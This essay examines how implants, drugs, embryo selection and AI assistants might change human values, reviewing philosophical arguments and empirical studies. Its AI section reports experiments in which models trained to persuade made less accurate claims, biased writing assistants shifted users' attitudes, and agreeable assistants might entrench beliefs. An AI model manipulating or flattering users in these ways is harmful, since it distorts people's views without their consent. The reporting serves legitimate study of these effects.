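The last change is very hard to undo because she feels no loss. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson points out that experience and thought might repair damaged beliefs or abilities, but people whose deep values have changed won't want to change them back.

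It's often difficult to tell from outside which kind of change has happened. In a talk on Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* page, Hanson said that by "values" people often mean things that shift more easily than final values, such as their faction's positions or symbols that help a group coordinate. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* takes up the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list of ways a society's values can change. People can acquire or abandon a value, and it can spread to different parts of society. They can also rank it differently against other values, apply it to new things, or change the standard for meeting it. A society that extended privacy to unspoken thoughts would be applying an old value to a new thing, without anyone needing a new final value.

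Hopster (2022) notes in *Future value change* that the range of possible future values is vast and that philosophers lack a clear account of its limits. It seems easier to identify what could change people's values than to guess which values they will end up with.

### Acting directly on motivation

Some brain circuits make things feel attractive, frightening or dull. If a drug or implant alters these circuits, its user feels drawn to different things and spends more time on them. The user forms habits and friendships around these new pursuits, and after a few years may think they really are more important than what they used to care about. This could happen without the designers intending it, because a brain chemical can have more than one effect. Methylphenidate, for example, helps people concentrate partly by raising levels of dopamine, which also plays a part in motivation.

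*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum essay about making people superintelligent through brain-computer interfaces, describes an extreme case in which an electrode in a patient's right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, produced erotic sensations. She pressed the button that activated it so often that she neglected all her obligations.

She may not have valued pressing the button, and may even have wished she could stop. The essay also mentions people with clinical depression, who say they want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy but can't. Their motivation has changed without changing their values, at least so far. An intervention that changes motivation changes final values only if the person also stops minding its effect.

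People who still mind can ask a doctor to switch the device off, so trial periods and reversible devices would prevent many such changes. A commenter on the essay proposes a stricter check for uploads, in which a saved earlier version would examine the modified one and undo the modification if necessary. Nobody can keep a spare copy of a living brain, but Ruth could appoint a friend to decide for her. She would have to do it before the operation, because afterwards she might see no reason to let the friend interfere.

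According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, uploading itself would carry more risk of value drift than the other methods. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer strongly influence what people value, but their physiology is more varied than the outer layer's, so scientists would find them harder to model. Engineers would probably copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever worked. An upload might then excel on every test of reasoning but no longer care about its children.

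### New things to care about

An augmentation that doesn't act on motivation can still change values. Ruth, a hypothetical worker, first uses a joint-thinking implant because her job requires it. She and two colleagues find that they can also use it to compose music together. They get good at it and start meeting in the evenings. Ten years later, she values the activity for its own sake. She would take a large pay cut to keep the group going, and would find it odd to be asked what it was for.

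Ruth's evenings are limited, so she reads fewer novels and sees Tom less. She never decides that novels or Tom are less important, but people often stop caring about things they stop doing.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suggests a way to see such cases as discoveries. He borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis on which, roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, shared composition could have been a value for Ruth at thirty, even though she had no way of appreciating it then. But she can't become acquainted with shared composition without the implant, and the implant may also change what she is disposed to want. Lewis's test works best when getting to know something doesn't otherwise change the person judging it.

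This route requires a capacity that lets people do something new. A person who can move a cursor slightly faster will mostly do the same things slightly faster. Even a powerful new capacity may have little effect on someone who uses it only at work, or whose closest friends don't have it. Ruth, for example, probably still reads novels mainly because of Tom.

### Noticing that values conflict

Most people hold some values that conflict, and get by because they rarely think about them at the same time. Suppose Ruth believes that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's, and that she should look after her own town first. With a better memory, she keeps noticing when the two beliefs conflict. She finds this uncomfortable, so she eventually gives one up or works out a compromise.

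Hanson thinks people should do more of this. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, he told the philosopher Agnes Callard that the mind is full of material that arrived hastily and without careful thought. In *You Are Not Your Values*, he compares values to clothes. People identify with their clothes but take them off when they find a large tear. Similarly, someone who learned that their values came from a broken process might look for better ones.

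Evolution is one source of values that people might come to distrust. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them. For example, parents who favoured their own children left more descendants. Selection would have produced this preference whether or not one's own children really matter more than other people's, so the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that they do. Dale and Saad ask which values to give AI systems, but an augmented person who understood the origins of her own feelings in detail would face the same argument about many of them.

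Reasoning can show that two values conflict, but it can't by itself show which one to drop. A reader of *You Are Not Your Values* objected that you can criticise a value only by showing that it conflicts with another value you hold. If that's right, better reasoning makes a person's values more consistent without introducing alien ones. Two people could still start with the same conflict, resolve it in opposite ways, and end up further apart than before.

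People can also refuse to revise their values. Clever people are often good at finding excuses for what they already wanted to do, and an implant might make them better at it. Debunking arguments can also apply too broadly. If evolution undermines every value equally, Ruth has no more reason to give up loving her daughter than to give up anything else.

### Who adopts and who has children

A society's values can change even if everyone in it keeps their own. Suppose that 70 per cent of augmented people put career before family, compared with 30 per cent of unaugmented people. If a tenth of the population is augmented, the overall share is 34 per cent. If six-tenths are, it appears to rise to 54 per cent.

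That calculation assumes that later adopters resemble the early ones. If ambitious people merely get their implants first, later adopters will keep their existing values, and the overall share will stay at 34 per cent. That share would rise only if augmentation changes the people who adopt it, or if early adopters have more children or more influence.

Augmented people may spread their values more by influencing others than by having children. Hanson's *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015) reviews a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people learn very early to notice whom others look up to, and then copy those people's preferences along with their skills. If augmented people hold most of the admired jobs, unaugmented people will copy them. Tom's children might pick up their aunt's values without getting an implant.

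Parents could also choose their children's temperaments. With ten embryos and a score that explained 1 per cent of the variance in some trait, such as willingness to take risks, the selection formula for IQ gives an average shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is very little, and parents who wanted cautious children would partly cancel out those who wanted bold ones. Germline engineering could produce much larger shifts if scientists knew which variants to use. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* admits that the baby can't consent, and replies that parents could also choose genes that make it exceptionally healthy and sane. But parents may disagree about what a sane child is like, and some will have obedience in mind.

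A law that limited selection to serious diseases would stop most of this. If everyone could afford implants, early adopters would lose much of their advantage, though everyone might then change together. Children also don't always turn out as their parents intended. Hanson expects groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and Mennonites, to make up a growing share of the population. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* replies that such groups will change as they grow, and that some members may rediscover liberal values and split off. The grandchildren of people who engineered their families for ambition might also turn away from their families' values.

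### Competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate much of what people value, even if nobody wants this. Humour, love, art, games and conversation all take time and resources. If some beings care about these things while others put everything they have into growth and reproduction, the second group will grow faster and eventually own nearly everything. Bostrom suggests that these activities survived in the past partly because they were hard-to-fake signals of a person's qualities. Beings who could prove their qualities with less effort, perhaps by letting an auditor inspect their minds, would no longer need to dance or tell jokes for that purpose.

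How quickly would this happen? Suppose that the wealth of people who reinvest all their returns grows at a rate *g*. Others spend a share *h* of their returns on things they value for their own sake, so their wealth grows at *g*(1 − *h*). If both groups start with the same wealth, then after *t* years the first is richer by a factor of

e^(*ght*).

If *h* is a tenth and *g* is 3 per cent a year, the first group takes about 1,500 years to become a hundred times richer. If the economy doubles every year, it takes 66 years. Competition through savings would therefore hardly matter during a transhuman phase with ordinary growth, but it could matter a great deal after a singularity.

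Competition for jobs could change values much sooner. Today, a lawyer whose colleagues work every evening can force herself to do the same and resent it. If a drug could remove her wish to see her friends, she might take it to keep her job. Her colleagues would then have to consider taking it too, even though each of them might prefer that it didn't exist.

*Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that he later extended the argument to artificial minds. Such minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they were hardly separate individuals. They might not be conscious if consciousness did not help them earn wages. The Earth could then have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

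Bostrom replied in 2004 that a "singleton" could prevent this outcome. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could tax beings who had given up everything except growth and subsidise the others, so that giving up love or music no longer gave an advantage. A single country that tried this would fall behind countries that didn't. The singleton would also have to exist before the beings devoted only to growth became strong enough to defy it.

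A singleton would probably work, but it is a drastic solution. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. If it could suppress every competitor, it could also lock in its own values. During a transhuman phase, milder measures might be enough, such as governments banning employers from asking staff to take motivation drugs. These bans would have to be enforced in most places the employers could move to.

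### Would people protect their values?

One objection to all of these routes is that if you care about something, you have a reason to keep caring about it, because you will do less for it if you stop.

Decision theorists can make this precise. Let *U* be an agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. The agent can either keep *U* or replace it with some other function *U*′. Its abilities will be the same in both cases. By the standard of *U*, a future self that pursues *U* as well as it can will do at least as well as one that pursues *U*′:

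E[*U* | pursues *U*] ≥ E[*U* | pursues *U*′].

The agent uses *U* to make this choice too, so it generally has no reason to switch and will protect the goals it has. One exception is when a powerful rival will cooperate only with agents that have changed their goals.

Bostrom relied on this kind of reasoning in the 1998 exchange. He wrote that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, and he saw nothing implausible in one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and pursue a worthier goal, because that tendency is at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share.

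Augmented people would have one, at least to begin with, so this argument offers them much less assurance. It assumes that the agent can keep its *U* separate from the rest of its mind, and human values don't seem to work like that. In *You Are Not Your Values*, Hanson distinguishes at least four kinds in each person. Learning metrics determine what feels like a win, status markers determine whom and what to respect, norms require or forbid particular actions, and priorities settle the remaining choices. A drug could change what feels like a win without changing the norms, and it is unclear which of these the person should protect.

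Protecting a person's explicit preferences during augmentation may not be enough to preserve her values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that explicit representations in the brain can't account for all of our values, which also lie in how a mind divides up the possibilities it considers. A loyal friend, for example, may never weigh the benefits of betrayal because betrayal doesn't occur to her as an option. An implant that helped her think of more options could make her less loyal without changing any preference she could name.

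A person also has to know in advance which changes will affect their values, and be able to prevent those changes. Nobody can reliably predict this even for ordinary decisions such as having a child or moving abroad, and people make those decisions anyway. The kind of agent the inequality describes would refuse to become a parent if it expected to care less about its present goals afterwards.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful, and predicts that people's values will become more stable as they understand themselves better. Someone who knew how reward worked in her own brain could notice a change early and correct it. She could also use that knowledge to make herself want whatever was convenient. The author admits having no tools for bad outcomes that are hard to foresee, and proposes choosing the first candidates for their record of kindness. That makes sense, but it means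 relying on the person's existing character. A commenter would look for people who had made great sacrifices to keep promises, with no expectation of reward. Such people might keep their commitments to others even if their feelings changed.

Even perfect protection of a person's final values might preserve very little. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson raises the possibility that the only thing each of us values throughout life is the respect of our associates, and that we adopt whatever other values win it. Ruth could keep that one final value from thirty to sixty and still change her mind about promises, novels and her brother because her associates had changed.

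### Is culture enough by itself?

Hanson doubts that new technology adds as much to value drift as people fear, because human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. He lists changes in his own lifetime that nobody chose in advance and that required no implants. Religion, patriotism and militarism have declined greatly, while acceptance of gay and transgender people has grown. Couples used to treat marriage as the foundation of adult life and now treat it as something to do once the rest is in place. Parents are now expected to give their children far more attention.

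He doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks most possible cultures are harsh and dysfunctional, and that ours is drifting among them without a plan. He argues that people who worry about drift should have been worrying already. He accepts that genetic engineering will allow further changes, and that uploads may add more by modifying their brains directly.

*How Plastic Are Values?* cites examples from Henrich's book. About a quarter of the world's adults regularly eat chilli peppers, although the active ingredient triggers a pain channel in mammals. Children who see admired adults eating chillies gradually come to enjoy the burning. In one experiment, people who had watched someone else take electric shocks calmly had lower and steadier heart rates when they received shocks themselves. Hanson concludes that future people could, within limits, learn to like a wide range of things that we would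 find unpleasant.

Yet someone who learns to like chillies has acquired a taste, and still wants to enjoy their food and to resemble people they admire. The decline of patriotism is better evidence of a change in final values, although some of the decline may come from new beliefs about what wars achieve. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which Hanson himself makes a similar distinction. He thinks parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values should first ask whether patriotism, say, was ever one of their core values.

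Culture may also have changed so much only within bounds set by human nature. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let *v*ₜ be the distance, in generation *t*, between a society's typical values and those that human biology favours. Suppose that

*v*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*v*ₜ + *e*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is a random cultural shift with standard deviation *s*, and *k* is the strength with which biology pulls values back. If *k* is 0, values wander further and further without limit. If *k* lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of *v* settles down at *s*/√(1 − (1 − *k*)²). With *k* = 0.2 that is about 1.7*s*, and with *k* = 0.02 it is about 5*s*.

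These values of *k* are invented, but they illustrate a gap in Hanson's examples, which suggest that *s* is large but give little evidence about *k*. Human cultures vary widely, but parents nearly everywhere love their children, and people everywhere make friends and care about their reputations. Drugs that act on motivation, and parents who choose their children's temperaments, could weaken the biological pull that brings people back to these things. In this example, culture would then shift values about three times as far, even if it changed no faster than it does now.

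## Have existing drugs, implants and AI assistants changed what people value?

Existing drugs, implants and AI assistants have changed how some people feel, what they believe and how they behave. There is much less evidence that these technologies have changed what anyone values for its own sake, partly because researchers have seldom tried to measure that. They have mostly measured personality, mood, political opinions or choices in laboratory games, all of which can change while a person's final values stay the same.

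Nobody has followed people through a large gain in intelligence either, because no method can yet produce one. The nearest evidence comes from patients with electrodes in their brains, volunteers who took a drug, pupils who had to stay in school longer under a new law, and people who wrote with an AI system or argued with one.

### Electrodes in the brain

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes far below the brain's surface and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor and stiffness, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Because these electrodes change brain activity, while Neuralink's implant only records it, they are the best existing test of whether an implant can act directly on motivation.

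Ethicists have argued for years about whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes who a patient is. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, think much of this argument takes the change for granted. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned such changes, but only 64 first-hand studies of patients, 43 of which did not support a direct link between DBS and personality change. The balance between theory and first-hand evidence has hardly improved since. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 works from the past ten years, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 had quantitative data.

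The figure of 43 out of 64 is weaker evidence than it seems. A study can fail to support a link because stimulation changed nobody, or because the researchers asked only about tremor and mood. Better trials would help, but Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, argue that the designs Gilbert's group calls for may not reveal whether stimulation directly causes personality change. If stimulation made five patients bolder and five more timid, the group's average could stay the same even though ten people had changed. A trial that switched the current on and off would also miss any change that had built up over years of living differently.

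In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 32 Parkinson's patients and a close relative of each rated the patient's personality before and after treatment. Of the 17 patients who had electrodes, 12 said they had become less extraverted, 11 less conscientious, and 11 more neurotic (roughly, more prone to worry and low moods). Fourteen of these patients' relatives also reported that the patient had become more neurotic.

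The other 15 patients had no electrodes. They had a pump that fed a gel containing levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, into the gut. Ten of them also reported becoming less conscientious, about the same proportion as among the patients with electrodes, so the electrodes may not be the cause. Everyone was also rating the past from memory, and half of the patients with electrodes had started treatment at least four years earlier. Their disease would have progressed in that time, and Parkinson's can itself cause depression, apathy and poor judgement, according to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, name the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research.

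Interviews are more direct evidence about values because people can describe what changed. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become impulsive, irritable, selfish or withdrawn. One man had begun to cry at films. His relative also said he now did the things he liked and didn't need many people around him, with only a hint of this before the operation. He may have cared less about company, or found it more tiring. Some of the changes people described faded within months, and others lasted.

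Deep brain stimulation for OCD may be intended to change the person. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that patients who are free of their obsessions can act more in line with their own desires and needs. In *Becoming more oneself?*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 OCD patients about the treatment, and some of them felt that they had become more themselves. A woman who stops checking the locks for four hours a day and starts seeing her friends has changed her life a great deal, but she probably wanted to see them all along, which is why she agreed to the surgery. In that case, stimulation removed an obstacle to acting on her values. These reports are a poor guide to how a healthy person would feel after getting an implant to think better, because that person would have no illness to recover from.

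Stimulation also created a new preference in one patient, though it was only a taste in music and lasted only while the current was on. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man with OCD who had never been much of a music lover. Some months after his operation, he heard a Johnny Cash song and soon wanted to listen to nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

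### One dose and a moral choice

Drug experiments avoid several of these problems because researchers can give healthy people either a drug or a placebo and compare their choices. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two such studies. In the first, 89 volunteers took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases the action of the brain chemical serotonin. In the second, 86 took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine.

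Each volunteer then made 172 choices between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. The computer carried out one of the choices at the end, so any of them could have real consequences. Neither the stranger nor the experimenters knew what the volunteer had chosen.

The researchers fitted a model to these choices. Let Δ*m* be the extra money from choosing one option over the other and Δ*s* the extra shocks. Leaving out a correction for people's dislike of losses, the extra value of that option is

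Δ*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*.

The number κ measures how much the person minds causing pain. At κ = 0 they will accept any number of shocks for a little more money, and near κ = 1 they will give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

On the placebo, people would give up 35p to spare themselves a shock and 44p to spare the stranger one. On citalopram, these amounts rose to 60p and 73p. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The drug didn't change their pain thresholds, so the shocks presumably hurt just as much.

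Of all the drug studies, this one comes closest to measuring what people value, because they had to give something up and nobody was watching them choose. Citalopram made people care more about preventing pain, whoever felt it, but hardly changed their concern for others relative to themselves. They valued sparing a stranger pain about a quarter more than sparing themselves on the placebo, and about a fifth more on the drug. The study therefore doesn't show that citalopram makes people kinder. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a possible mechanism, in which serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to end badly.

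People who took levodopa no longer minded a stranger's pain significantly more than their own, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the session. The evidence for this effect was weaker (p = 0.04), so the result needs to be replicated.

An earlier experiment, *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), shows how a drug might favour one value over another. Volunteers who took citalopram were more likely to say that killing one person to save five was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject an unfair offer in a game where rejecting it would cost the other player money. A stronger dislike of doing harm had thus made them less willing to punish unfairness. In Rescher's terms, they may have ranked two of their existing values differently.

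Both experiments tested people within hours of a single dose. Patients take citalopram every day for months or years, so a single dose can't show whether their moral choices change permanently or return to normal as the brain adapts.

### Psychedelics and what people believe

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, which is found in certain mushrooms, alter perception and the sense of self for several hours. People who take them often say the experience changed their lives. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) tested one version of this claim in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*. They asked people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony about the nature of reality, for example whether the mind is just a product of the brain, and asked them again four weeks and six months after the ceremony.

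On average, people moved away from the view that everything is physical. The effect size was *d* = 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, and it was larger among people who had never taken a psychedelic before. These effect sizes are measured in standard deviations of the individual changes, since dividing the reported six-month *t* statistic, 5.07, by √122 also gives 0.46. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the people had moved away from physicalism by six months and about a third had moved towards it. Only 122 of the 866 survey participants were in the six-month comparison, and those whose lives had changed may have been keener to keep answering.

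Both the drug and the other people at the ceremony seem to have mattered. In the statistical model that fitted best, people's beliefs changed more if they had felt emotionally in step with the others, and this depended on how prone they were to conform. Someone who spends a night among people who believe in other realms may come to believe in them too.

Timmermann and colleagues also used a randomised trial for depression, in which 30 patients received psilocybin and 29 received the antidepressant escitalopram. Beliefs shifted only in the psilocybin group. The test comparing the two groups gave *p* = 0.041, but it was one-tailed, so it counted only a shift in the direction the researchers expected. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which most journals would not treat as significant.

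Later studies with larger samples or stricter controls have mostly found less change. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist Believer Status* (2024) followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Afterwards, participants attributed more of a mind to plants and rocks, but their views on dualism and on whether God exists changed little or not at all. Believing that a plant has a mind could still change how someone treats plants, but they would be applying a value they already held to something new.

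Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, looked at political opinion. They used five statements, such as that schools should teach children to obey authority. An earlier uncontrolled study had found that psilocybin made depressed patients less authoritarian, but none of the three new studies found a significant change:

- a survey of people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, of whom 269 answered after two weeks and 180 after four;
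- an experiment in which 28 healthy people took an ineffective 1 mg dose of psilocybin and then a full 25 mg dose four weeks later;
- a randomised trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram in 59 patients, apparently the same trial in which metaphysical beliefs had shifted.

Average scores started at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they had little room to fall. Simonsson and colleagues suggest that psychedelics may amplify the influence of a person's political surroundings. If so, the drugs would make people's opinions easier to change, and the direction of change would depend on their culture. In the model of cultural drift at the end of the discussion of routes, that would increase *s*, the typical size of a cultural shift, without changing the pull of biology.

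### A trial that asked about values

The most relevant trial so far compared psilocybin with a placebo and included questions about values. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 89 healthy adults who took 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. On days 8 and 85, participants filled in a 50-item questionnaire about how their values and attitudes had changed since the session, rating each item from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The table gives the average differences from placebo at day 85. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

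| Self-reported change | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | +0.39 | +0.37 |
| Appreciation of life | +0.63 | +0.52 |
| Concern for others | +0.38 | +0.51 |
| Concern with social and planetary values | +0.13* | +0.13* |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 | −0.10* |

Most of these differences were slightly larger than on day 8. If people answered accurately, a single afternoon made healthy adults care noticeably more about others for at least twelve weeks, which would be a real change in values.

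There are good reasons to doubt the answers. The questionnaire asks people to judge their own change, and nobody measured their values before the session. Although the capsules looked alike, most participants could probably tell from the effects what they had taken, and many people have heard that psilocybin makes you more loving. The participants also took a standard personality test before the session and on both later dates, and their scores changed no differently on psilocybin than on placebo. People who had become more concerned for others would probably score higher on agreeableness, but both psilocybin groups averaged slightly lower than the placebo group, by amounts well within the range of chance.

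A higher dose didn't produce a larger change either. How strongly people had felt at one with the world during the session partly explained the changes. This is consistent with a real effect of the experience, but also with people finding the session moving and concluding that it must have changed them.

*Psychedelic unselfing* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes using established scales to test whether psychedelics change people's values. On the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scales, for example, people rate how important things like security, achievement and kindness are to them. Researchers could give these scales to volunteers before a dose and again a year later, and ask friends who didn't know about the dose whether the volunteer had changed.

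A study can also mention values without measuring whether they change. In *Psychological flexibility as a mechanism of change in psilocybin-assisted therapy*, patients with depression scored higher after psilocybin on a questionnaire about living according to their values. The gain lasted until week 16 but was not significantly larger than the change after placebo. Even a clear gain would have meant that these patients were living more by the values they already had.

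### Schooling and genes

None of these treatments makes people more intelligent. One way to study how thinking better might affect values is to look at changes in school-leaving laws. When a government raises the leaving age, children born just after the cut-off have to stay for another year, while those born slightly earlier can leave. Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing more and less intelligent people, who also differ in upbringing, income and social circle.

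In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of school raises IQ by one to five points. Choosing among ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by a comparable few points, so school reforms are a rough model of how a modest augmentation might affect a whole population.

Extra schooling has shifted political views in different directions. Marshall (2016), in *Education and Voting Conservative*, studied a British reform that kept almost half of the population at school for at least a year longer. Each additional year made people 12 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative in later life. Cavaille and Marshall (2019), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, found that across six reforms in Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, an additional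 year of secondary school made people less opposed to immigration decades later.

Marshall explains the first result by saying that schooling raised people's incomes, and people with higher incomes are more likely to favour lower taxes. A plumber who wants to provide for his family may vote for lower taxes once he earns more, without having changed what he wants for them. Augmented people might change their politics for the same reason if their implants made them rich. The immigration result is harder to explain by income alone. School might have taught pupils facts about other countries, introduced them to different people, or led them into jobs where they didn't compete with immigrants. Any of these could change someone's opinion, and we can't use the reforms to separate their effects from the effect of being able to think better.

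Siblings share a home, but chance decides which of their parents' genetic variants each one inherits. So if the sibling with the higher polygenic score for intelligence tends to hold different views, the shared home can't explain the difference. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 300 biological and adoptive families. Within families, higher scores predicted more socially liberal and less authoritarian views.

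This comparison of siblings is probably the best evidence that intelligence itself affects what people care about, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The sibling with the higher score usually spends longer in education and may move to a city and make friends with other graduates, who could have changed this sibling's views as easily as better reasoning could. Social liberalism also mixes values with beliefs. For example, two people can care equally about children but disagree about whether divorce harms children.

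These differences are all within the ordinary human range. A gain of five points might make someone a little more liberal, but a gain of 50 wouldn't necessarily have ten times the effect. At some level of ability, people might reject the questions in today's surveys.

### AI assistants

An AI assistant can influence its users without making them more intelligent. Experiments on persuasion provide the clearest measurements. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and compared their agreement with a stated position before and after. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

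The experiment measured opinions rather than final values. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. This suggests that people mostly changed their minds about facts. For example, someone who hears that a housing policy will raise rents may turn against it because they still care about tenants.

People can also change their views without being given an argument. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that a writing assistant biased for or against social media changed the views of people who used it to write about the subject. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while software suggested sentence endings that always favoured one side. Their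 attitudes moved towards that side, even when they were warned about the bias. The experiments measured attitudes just after the writing session, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

Assistants may also make people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. A person who accepts a suggested sentence about Christmas may still care more about Diwali, so the experiment shows a change in language, not necessarily in values. The change in language could affect values if people gradually came to describe their own lives in the assistant's terms.

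All of these experiments are short compared with years of daily use. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of what such use might do. A user's beliefs affect what they ask, the assistant adapts to the user and tends to agree, and the user trusts the reply and asks a narrower question next time. The user becomes more confident without learning anything new. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call this "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed move towards a state the person would not normally have reached alone. They expect it to spread to non-users too. If one member of a family grows certain about politics and stops checking claims, the others may start to accept weaker evidence.

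The theory is a set of conjectures about beliefs, confidence and behaviour, with no data of its own. It would also apply to values if Aronowitz is right that our values lie partly in which possibilities we consider. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect users to stop considering some alternatives because the conversation keeps returning to others. For example, after ten years of asking an assistant how to get promoted, someone might no longer think of a less demanding job as an option.

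An agreeable assistant could also make people's values more fixed. If it keeps telling people that they are right, they may hold on to values that an argument with a friend would have changed, and the values of different people might move further apart. The convergence in writing style suggests that assistants make people more alike, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Finding out which is stronger would require a study that followed the same users for years, with a comparison group.

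### How far the evidence supports each route

Of the ways technology might change what people value, acting directly on motivation has the best support. Within hours, citalopram changed the price that healthy people put on pain, and electrical brain stimulation gave one man a passion for a particular singer. A powerful motivational implant would very likely change what its users pursue. We don't yet know whether they would come to endorse their new motives. Doctors could begin to find out by asking long-term stimulation patients, while the current is off, whether they want it back on and why.

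There is almost no evidence about people who gain a new ability and grow attached to what it lets them do. None of the treatments gave anyone an ability like Ruth's joint composition. OCD patients who get back several hours a day are the closest case, but they mostly return to activities that other people already enjoy.

The sibling comparisons fit the idea that better thinkers notice conflicts among their values and revise them, but they fit several other explanations equally well. None of these studies measured whether people's values had become more consistent, as they should have if the idea is right.

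For embryo selection, the likely side effect on values is small. Suppose that an extra standard deviation of IQ made people a fifth of a standard deviation more socially liberal, which is an invented figure. The 5.7 points that the best current score might add would then make a selected child

(5.7/15) × 0.2 ≈ 0.08

standard deviations more liberal than a sibling chosen at random. Nobody would notice this in one child. Over several generations of selection it could add up, if culture didn't change much faster in the meantime.

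No experiment has tested whether competition pushes people to give up what they value. But the example of Marshall's voters suggests that people's politics can change with their economic position, which a transhuman phase might alter considerably.

The AI experiments also suggest that an assistant's designer can influence users through its suggestions, even when they know the suggestions are slanted. This influence requires neither a new ability nor a change to the brain. An implant that helped Ruth finish her thoughts could influence her in the same way, and she would find it harder than someone at a keyboard to tell which thoughts had started as suggestions.

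## Would changed values be better, worse or only different?

At sixty, Ruth no longer keeps promises when breaking them wouldn't hurt her. This is a loss by the values she held at thirty, but by her current values she has only stopped worrying about something unimportant. Anyone who calls the change better or worse has to choose a standard, and the two obvious ones, her earlier values and her current ones, lead to different judgments.

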